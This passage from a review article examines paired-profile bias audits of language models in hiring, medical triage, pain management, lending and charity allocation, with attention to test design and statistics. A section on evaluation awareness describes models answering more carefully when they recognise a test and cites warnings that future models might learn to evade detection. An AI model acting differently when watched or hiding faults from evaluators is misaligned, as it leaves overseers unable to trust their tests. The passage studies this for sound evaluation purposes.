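Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across model generations. They suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality, then back towards it as methods matured. Their data support the narrower claim that thirteen models released since 2024 do not penalise Black names on average in this task.

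This before-and-after comparison uses only one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and other models from that period did not all behave like it, at least on gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested Llama 2, Mistral, an early Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, so a preference for women was already common in older models.

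The gaps also do not shrink steadily after 2024. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, but their gaps are 3.01 and 0.16 points. Differences in size, developer and training method could all produce this pattern, but the study did not vary them separately.

The task was also much simpler than real screening. The prompt gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but did not describe what the job required. Each model had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning can change such results in either direction, as the medical tests below show. The paper also does not explain why gpt-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though the prompt was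 the same.

Results also depend on the question asked. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked their models what salary to offer, most offered women less than men, although the same models had favoured women in hiring. The gap was under three cents per dollar across all industries. Keita and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek and Llama. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had each model estimate a salary both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

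Part of that salary gap came from wording. The male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often write about men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Each model acted as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate for all four models in both roles. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised it for three models in the recruiter role and one in the expert role. An employer that uses a model for both shortlisting and pay could therefore find a small advantage for women in shortlisting and a small disadvantage in pay.

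### Identical patients in the emergency department

The human baseline is less clear in medicine because researchers mostly compare real patients, who may differ in ways the records omit. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the most serious cases. Staff were 41% more likely to underestimate the urgency of Black men's cases than of white women's.

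The best-known test of language models on such cases comes from Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system and medical school, and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Some models recommended more care, especially mental health evaluations, for certain groups without a medical reason. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

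An earlier preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), describes a smaller version of the experiment in more detail. This version used 500 invented cases, 23 patient descriptions and a control with no description. The nine models were GPT-4o and two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families. Newer models have since replaced all nine. For each case, the models decided how urgent it was, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

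The effects varied greatly between these questions. GPT-4o recommended a mental health assessment 73% more often for homeless patients than for the control patient. Urgency ratings differed little, and only two of the nine models showed any significant differences. Where race did affect urgency, models rated Black patients as more urgent; Llama-3.1-70B rated them 2.7% more urgent than the control. The headline finding of bias in "triage" therefore comes mainly from mental health referrals.

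The mental health result is weaker where it compares labelled patients with unlabelled ones, because this mixes the effect of the group with the effect of having any label. The preprint lists five cases, such as a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box, in which at least five models added a mental health assessment once the patient had a label. Two physicians found no clinical reason for the assessments. In four of the five cases, the label "heterosexual" had the same effect as "gay/lesbian". Mentioning sexual orientation in a note about back pain may suggest that it is relevant. The presence of a label cannot be the whole explanation, because Omar and colleagues also found that LGBTQIA+ patients got these recommendations about 32% more often than heterosexual patients. They did not repeat the prompts to see how much the answers varied by chance.

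### Newer medical tests

In early 2025, the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* described demographic bias in medical models as pervasive. Tests of newer models show more mixed results.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on real emergency records from a Boston hospital. They added an invented first name to each record, then made a second version with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group. The models rated both versions in each of the 9,346 pairs on the Emergency Severity Index, a US scale that runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers also tested the models on the records with name, age and gender removed.

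| Model | Pairs with different levels after gender swap | Cases where the woman was less urgent, per case where the man was | Pairs with different levels after removing name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |

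Young and Matthews count all five models as sensitive to gender because each exceeded a 5% threshold set in advance (first column). But some of those changes may not be due to gender. The last column gives the rate of changed answers after identifying details were removed. The two versions of a pair should then contain the same text, so any remaining differences probably come from the model answering the same prompt inconsistently. For three of the models, answers changed about as often or more often without any mention of gender. The comparison is imperfect, since removing the patient's age may itself make a model less consistent, and the researchers measured repeat variation directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, where it was 0.4%.

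The direction of the changes is better evidence, which is why McNemar's test looks at how the discordant pairs split. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a man and a woman different urgency levels, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, in roughly 8% of pairs compared with 4%. The ratio fell to 1.00 when the identifying details were removed, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3.1 did treat women as less urgent. Gemini-3-Flash showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. The other three models were close to even, although Nemotron-3-Super's slight tendency to rate men as less urgent was statistically significant.

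The same two researchers, Young and Matthews, got a different result for pain in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They wrote six pain cases and gave them to 17 models, some in several configurations. They also gave most of the models 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name. In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction.

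A non-significant result could mean that the study was too small, so Young and Matthews also checked how large a difference their data could rule out. For pain ratings, every difference was reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In the first part of the research, which tested four models on six cases, the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so a harmful difference could have gone unnoticed. For comparison, Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

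The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital that checked only for equal treatment could adopt a model at either extreme.

Asking a model to reason step by step can also affect how its answers differ between groups. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases with eight race and sex labels. With a basic prompt, diagnostic accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, and in four of those it was lower for Black patients. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, no comparison showed a significant difference. In *EQUITRIAGE*, however, the same request made four of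 the five models change their answers more often between men and women, and all five agreed less with the hospital's nurses. Step-by-step reasoning therefore can't be assumed to reduce bias in a new task.

### When should two patients get different answers?

A name should not affect whether an applicant gets an interview, but a patient's sex, age or circumstances can change the right medical decision. Abdominal pain has possible causes in a young woman that it cannot have in a man, and a homeless patient may need a hospital bed for a wound that another patient could keep clean at home.

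Studies differ in how they handle cases where a patient's sex might justify different treatment. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) defines bias as different treatment of clinically identical patients without a clinical justification, so someone must decide what counts as a justification. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases linked to one sex, such as prostate complaints, when they swapped patients' gender. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that sex may justify a different triage decision but assume for their test that it should not, because the Emergency Severity Index has no explicit rules based on demographics.

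That assumption can produce false alarms. If a model rates chest pain differently in a woman of 30 and a man of 30, the difference could reflect a stereotype or real knowledge about the risk of heart disease, and the test alone cannot show which. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes a similar limit in its own paired design, which can show that a demographic label changed the diagnosis but not why.

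A better approach is to ask clinicians, for each case, whether the answer should differ by group. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that 91% of the answers to paired questions about end-of-life care should not differ. So most differences in that test needed an explanation, but counting all of them as bias would have been wrong in about one case in eleven. Graders may share the prejudices the test is meant to find. It helps if they decide before seeing the model's answers, so that a fluent justification cannot sway them.

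The mental health results show most clearly why a difference in treatment that sounds justified can still be risky. LGBTQIA+ and homeless people have higher rates of depression on average, and GPT-4o often cited their vulnerability when it recommended a mental health assessment. But a group average is weak evidence that a patient who came in with back pain needs one. When Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o on 40 of these recommendations, it withdrew 24.

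### Lending

Early evidence on lending came from a 2024 experiment in which Bowen and colleagues gave language models real US mortgage applications with altered race labels and credit scores. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same finances. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and narrowed the gap in interest rates. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

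A more recent audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which Young and Matthews summarise, varied only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The two experiments used different models and signals of race, so comparing them does not show whether lending models have improved. Conclusions about lending still rely heavily on analogy with hiring.

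Swapping the name on a loan application may miss the more important problem because it leaves income and address unchanged. The test would not detect an approval gap like the one in Alcarva's study, which arose even without the sensitive attributes as inputs.

### What a name can signal

Testing with names assumes that the model links each name to the intended group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in 504 of their résumés, which also listed memberships and languages. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%. For the last two groups, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A test built on those résumés therefore compares clearly marked minority applicants with applicants of no obvious group, which is a little different from comparing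 them with white applicants.

Keita and colleagues cite research showing that people also infer education, income and citizenship from names. If a model scores "Lakisha" below "Emily", it may be responding to race, assumed social class, or both. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but not the influence of a class difference across the whole list. Gao and colleagues and Young and Matthews also took names from the 2004 experiment, which is so well known that current models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model might recognise such a name as part of a bias test and answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary applicant.

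Researchers can instead state the group outright, but real résumés rarely do, and a model trained to avoid discrimination may show less bias when the group is labeled. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias in pain treatment that explicit labels would hide, but they did not find one. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that explicit labels were the main cause of the gaps between groups in six small models that matched candidates to jobs, the reverse of what Young and Matthews expected.

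Models can respond to different signals even on the same task. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated women as less urgent when the researchers changed only the word for the patient's gender and kept the name. Gemini-3-Flash showed no bias in that test and favoured men only when the name and gender changed together. Changing the gender word alone would therefore have missed the bias in Gemini-3-Flash.

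### Age, disability, caste, dialect and combined identities

Most of the research focuses on race and binary gender, partly because names signal them easily. But Keita and colleagues cite a review of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 that found discrimination against older and disabled candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

Age is hard to test with paired profiles. A 60-year-old applicant usually has a longer career than a 30-year-old, so changing only the age makes the résumé implausible. If the tester also changes the work history, the applicants are no longer identical. In triage, age affects medical risk, so a model is often right to treat patients of different ages differently.

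The evidence on disability and dialect comes mostly from single experiments on older models. Keita and colleagues report that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it mentioned disability-related awards, and that models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. The dialect result is particularly relevant to chatbots that advise patients or customers directly, because those people write in their own words, and changing only the names in a prompt would not test the effect of dialect.

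Most of this work uses US categories, which do not fit every country. The surname test for caste bias by Roy and colleagues found no significant difference, but it was small and used invented résumés. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compares Han and ethnic minority patients in China, and also compares patients by education, income and insurance.

Testing each characteristic separately can also hide differences that appear when characteristics are combined. Keita and colleagues describe an experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Lee and colleagues tested combinations of sex and race in triage by giving seven models twelve versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The differences between men and women were larger in some racial groups than in others. Only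 190 patients remained after incomplete records were dropped, so the test can identify combinations to check in a larger sample but cannot reliably estimate how often each one changes the decision.

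## Why do bias tests of language models disagree?

Researchers have run similar paired-profile tests on language models and reached opposite conclusions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier tests. The models favoured women and minorities in two, penalised them in four, and showed mixed results in the other two.

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues found a penalty for Black names only in the oldest of their fourteen models. But the same model can also produce conflicting results. Lukk describes a 2024 experiment by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among several job candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing one candidate at a time. Gerszberg and colleagues found the same split between hiring and pay. Nghiem and colleagues changed both the question and the number of candidates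 in the prompt, so their experiment can't show which change caused the difference.

Some of the disagreement between bias tests may come from *instrument effects*, which are changes in the result caused by how a test is built rather than by how the model treats groups.

### Rating one person or ranking several

Lukk deliberately varied the format, using appeals for charity instead of job applications. The study took 75 handwritten appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and added names typical of four racial groups and two genders, making 600 versions. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

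When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. A gap of 0.09 is equivalent to one Black claimant in eleven getting an extra point. When the models ranked the appeals, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 behind, though that gap could be due to chance, and Black claimants showed no gap. There is therefore clear evidence of a reversal only for Asian claimants, and both of their gaps are tiny.

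The contrast was larger in the money task. When the appeals differed only in the names, the median model gave every claimant the same amount every time. Lukk then built disguised sets, in which each claimant had a different story and the names rotated across the stories, so that no single prompt looked like a bias test. In these, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

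Some of that rise is probably noise. The figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation pushes it above zero, and differing stories add more variation. Even $121 is small compared with the effect of the story. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it.

Other studies found that the format mattered less. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) had models compare job applicants two at a time, then repeated the experiment by having them rate applicants one at a time from 1 to 10. In both versions, the later stages of model training shifted results slightly against applicants over 40. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Chinese and Caucasian candidates did best both in head-to-head comparisons and when models scored and shortlisted candidates, although Indian candidates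 ranked lowest in the first format and Malay women in the second.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer credit and emergency triage. Each domain had 12 invented applications, and each application was shown under 40 different names. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two with publicly available weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The study made 40,726 requests, including follow-up experiments.

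The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with white names, and women with men. They made these four comparisons in three formats across three domains, and none of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Without a correction for multiple testing, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average, even if no model treated any group differently. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. Two research teams that skip the correction could easily report biases against different groups when neither bias exists.

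A correction can also hide a small, real effect. In lending, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.045 points higher than those with white names, about three standard errors from zero. This difference would be significant in a single test, with a p-value of about 0.003, but when one contrast stands out among 36, the correction requires a p-value below about 0.0014. Hiring showed almost the same advantage, 0.047 points, roughly half of what Lukk found for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe the hiring advantage as below their threshold, not as zero.

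Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign of a ranking penalty. They also sent Lukk's original appeals to their five models, and both gaps pointed in the same direction as before, although neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the charity appeals may therefore produce the reversal. The ranking instructions are another possible cause, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas they say earlier tests forced a strict order.

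### How small a gap could the study have missed?

Vohra and Ravikiran checked in two main ways whether their study was precise enough to find a gap.

The triage study first tested its analysis by planting disparities of known size in the rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The check shows that the method works for moderate gaps, but not that the study could have detected Lukk's ranking penalty, which was only 0.067.

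The second check was an *equivalence bound*. An ordinary significance test checks whether a gap differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks whether the gap is reliably smaller than a margin chosen in advance. To pass, the entire 90% confidence interval must lie within the margin. The researchers set the margins at Lukk's published gaps of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

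The original hiring rankings were too imprecise, since they left room for a gap of 0.174 positions. The researchers then collected four times as many additional rankings, and the pooled estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side:

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052

This is below the margin of 0.067, so the test excludes a gap that large. In lending and triage, where the researchers collected no additional rankings, the standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083. Even if the estimated gap had been zero, the intervals would have extended to 0.077 and 0.137, both outside the margin. The study could therefore have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in those rankings. For ratings, the researchers could exclude the published gap in all three domains.

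The hiring result has some weaknesses. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. Part of the added precision came from a change of statistical model, which narrowed the interval for the original data by about a third. The pooled estimate also compares Black names with white names, while the 0.067 margin comes from the penalty Lukk found for Asian names, so the estimate doesn't directly test that penalty.

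### List order, wording and mismatched résumés

The order in which applicants are listed can affect the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic gap in the rankings. The difference between these two effects is too uncertain to show that order matters more than group membership, but order matters at least about as much. If a tester always listed the white applicant first, the order effect alone could look like a racial gap larger than the one Lukk reported.

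The direction of the order effect also varies. Roy and colleagues showed their four models sets of four résumés in all 24 possible orders, and the strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last, so testers can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed advantage for the first résumé. Rotating the order stops the effect from creating an average gap between groups, but a real applicant usually appears in only one list, in one position, so the order can still affect their result.

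In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, an apparent effect of prompt wording came from a mistake in the study's design. With two reworded prompts, applicants with Black names averaged about 3.0 in hiring and those with white names about 3.4. But the schedule that matched names to résumés had put more of the Black names on weaker résumés, and the same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original prompt. When the researchers distributed the names evenly, the effect of wording disappeared.

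With only 12 résumés, such a mismatch can easily produce a false gap. Results from so few résumés are also hard to generalise, however many requests the researchers send. AgentFairBench, which used 24 profiles, found a gap of almost 15 percentage points between white men and Black women. Using 12 hiring profiles from the same project, Vohra and Ravikiran found a gap of 0.2 points between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions. The second result does not refute the first, because the models and comparisons differed, but it is a reason not to rely on a large gap from so few profiles.

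Format matters much more in question-and-answer benchmarks. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5, the same multiple-choice questions in 22 formats. The formats differed in details such as whether the choices had letters or numbers, and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. On BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, format typically explained more than half of the variation in a model's score. The rest came from repeated runs, so format mattered more than chance, but the differences could still be small. Some were large enough to change a score's sign. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero is fairest, GLM 4.7 Flash's score for sexual orientation was −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another. Models' fairness rankings also changed greatly between formats,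 which is a problem for buyers who use them to choose a product.

### Adding realistic details

Most tests use short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts more like those an employer would write. They began with a simple screening prompt, real résumés from information technology, and an instruction not to discriminate. In this setting, four open-weight models showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points.

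The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones, or women over men. Meta's description included language about diversity, but removing it made little difference.

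Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so it didn't help detect the bias.

These results are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, which came from minimal prompts with no employer. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with prompts like that. Gao and colleagues named the employer, and most of the racial gaps they found were about one point or less, so a company name alone may not be enough to produce much bias. Karvonen and Marks tested models that are now old, usually without a detailed job description in the prompt, so current screeners may behave differently. A deployer can find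 out how its screener behaves only by testing it with its own prompt.

### Model versions and settings

Developers update hosted models, so two teams that test the same model a few months apart may be testing different versions of it. Lukk used dated versions where developers offered them, but some developers offered none.

Model settings can also change a bias test's result. Vohra and Ravikiran ran most of their tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When they switched it on for two models, the hiring advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 rating points. This was an exploratory check, but deployers may well leave reasoning on.

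In their experiment on sampling settings, Zollo and colleagues used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3. They asked for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women while changing the guidance scale, a user-adjustable setting that gives more varied images at low values. At the lowest value, a classifier that detects sexual content gave the four groups similar scores. From the middle of the range upwards, it scored the pictures of Latina women far higher than the others. A developer that tested only the lowest value would have missed this difference. Measuring how much the temperature setting affects a résumé screener would need a separate test.

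### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model answers more carefully in a test than in ordinary use, the test will understate its bias.

*Value Leakage* (2026) gives experimental evidence that models can behave better when told they are being evaluated. It measured how far models' own values influenced their answers, then added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The influence fell sharply for almost all the models. The study did not test demographic bias.

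Lukk suggests that awareness may explain why the models divided money equally among claimants with identical stories. Or the reason may be that the prompts resembled bias tests in the models' training data. The simplest explanation is that an equal split was the right answer, since people with identical needs should get equal help.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results show why these explanations are hard to separate. Their models gave applicants equal ranks whenever they differed only in name, but also whenever they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the models were not reacting only to race. The researchers also showed the models the earlier prompts and asked what their purpose was, first as a multiple-choice question and then as an open one. The table shows how often the models identified a fairness or bias test.

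| Set of four applications | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models described the hobby sets as bias tests just as often as the racial ones, so the study can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of identical content. The bottom row contains no racial contrast, yet the models chose "fairness test" 74% of the time when it was on the list, so offering that option evidently prompted the answer. Disguising a test works well when measured by the open question.

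Results on evaluation awareness also depend on how it is measured. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that a question can detect awareness well in one model but do little better than chance in another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six open-weight models. That activity might reflect only the style of the prompts, so it does not show that the models act on the difference.

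Developers discuss the problem in their system cards, the reports they publish about a model's testing. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. OpenAI also uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model openly reasoned this way more often than GPT-5.5 did. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. It warned that far fewer visible faults in future models could be concerning, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

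These warnings mainly concern dangerous behaviour, and the cards give much less attention to bias in decisions. The only bias evaluation listed in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 measures "first-person fairness", meaning how a chatbot treats its own user, not a third person such as a job applicant. In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, Anthropic says only that the model performs similarly to earlier ones on bias. An employer would learn little from either about how the model screens résumés.

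### Choosing a test that the system passes

If reasonable tests give different answers, a developer can choose the one with the best result. Zollo and colleagues showed this with *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. They had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile questions about women, sent the questions to four chatbots, and counted the toxic replies. Across all seven sets of questions, Llama3-8B was the least protected chatbot, but on the set written by Mistral-7B, it looked like the fairest of the four.

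Conversation history could also change the ranking. Gemma-2-9B looked fairer than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but less fair when the question followed a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. All these chatbots are old, and the tests measured toxic replies rather than hiring decisions. Still, a developer who reported only one of these tests could have misled a buyer.

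Discrimination hacking, or *d-hacking*, is Zollo and colleagues' term for arriving at a test that suggests low bias but does not predict how the model behaves in use. It can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the developer of a résumé screener finds a racial gap in a ranking test. An engineer points out that the prompt forbids ties, which seems unrealistic. The team allows ties, the gap disappears, and the team publishes the second result. The change was defensible, but the team would probably not have looked for a flaw if the first test had found no gap.

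An unfair system is much more likely to pass at least one bias test if it is tested repeatedly. If it had a one-in-five chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it would have an 89% chance of passing at least one. Real tests overlap, so the real chance would be lower. A critic could also keep testing a fair system until it failed. The usual safeguard is to choose the main test before collecting data and to report every test added later, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

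### What a null result establishes

A report of "no significant bias" can mean several things. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of identical applications, every result was a tie, so the test could not show which group a model would favour if it had to choose. Their triage rankings of different applications produced an estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out the penalty Lukk reported.

Their yes-or-no hiring test is much more informative. The models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the confidence interval for the racial gap ran from 0.5 percentage points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour. Even a 0.5-point gap against Black applicants would give an impact ratio of about 0.99, compared with the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. A racial gap close to that threshold is therefore very unlikely for these models, prompts and 12 résumés.

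That result is still an average, and individual applicants can fare differently. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste-associated surnames, but some pairs of scores were far apart. For one software job, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from both résumés, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers found these cases by searching the results afterwards, so they do not establish a caste bias. However, an employer with a cut-off of 70 would have rejected one of two equally qualified people.

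Finding no bias when names are swapped also does not rule out bias from other details in the file. Karvonen and Marks found that adding membership of a historically Black college's alumni network to an anonymised résumé could produce a racial gap. A deployer that removes names before screening would still need to test for the effect of such details.

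## How can one tell whether a model's decisions are correct?

A tester can calculate an impact ratio from only the decisions and each applicant's group. Checking whether a screener picks the right people also requires knowing who the right people are, which employers rarely know.

### Why the right answer is usually missing

Suppose an employer hires 30 of 300 applicants on a model's advice, and 24 of them do the job well. The employer knows that 80% of its hires were good, but not how many of the other 270 applicants could have done the job. The model may have rejected no good candidates, if none of the 270 could have done it, or 270 of 294 (92%), if all of them could have. The employer's records fit both cases and everything in between. Lenders also face this problem, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem* because past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees.

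Employers often don't use even the outcome data they have. *Decision Traces* (2026), a study of hiring data on insurance agents, notes that commercial hiring platforms typically analyse résumés without connecting them to later job performance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 review of 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments, in which only one vendor had published validation studies of its models.

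Many researchers therefore use human judgement as the standard. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a software vendor compared language models with its own matching model, using past hiring decisions as the standard. A model that repeats recruiters' mistakes scores well on such a test, and the vendor's model had an advantage because its training data came from real hiring. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* found only a weak correlation between GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés and human ratings. This shows that the two sets of ratings are not interchangeable, but it does not show which set was right.

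Published benchmarks do have agreed answers, but a model may have memorised them.

### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues avoid these problems by writing new résumés whose correct order they know in advance. They divide the attributes in a résumé into those that are relevant to the job and those that are not. If one candidate has every relevant attribute that another has, plus at least one more, a valid screener must prefer the first. If both have the same relevant attributes, it must treat them as equal.

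These two rules lead to two measures. *Criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better-qualified candidate. *Discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains from choosing.

Castleman and colleagues built the unequal pairs from 186 job descriptions taken from a recruitment platform. They had language models write weaker and stronger versions of a base résumé, differing by one to three qualifications. Roy and colleagues later used the same method. For the equal pairs, Castleman and colleagues reworded the base résumé and gave the two copies names, awards or memberships that signalled different groups. The main experiments used 6,809 pairs.

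In one unequal pair, the candidates for a customer solutions engineer job had nearly identical profiles, but only one mentioned "technical curiosity and passion for staying current with industry trends", a qualification from the job description. That candidate was the correct choice, but six of the nine models abstained.

Another pair of résumés shows that the answer key can be debatable. One listed a computer science degree, the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. Castleman and colleagues count the abstentions as errors, but the qualification they had added was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". A model that accepted the second candidate's work history as equivalent could reasonably have abstained.

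### Results by model

The first two results columns give criterion validity as a range because scores differed slightly depending on whether Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the résumés. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
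| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |

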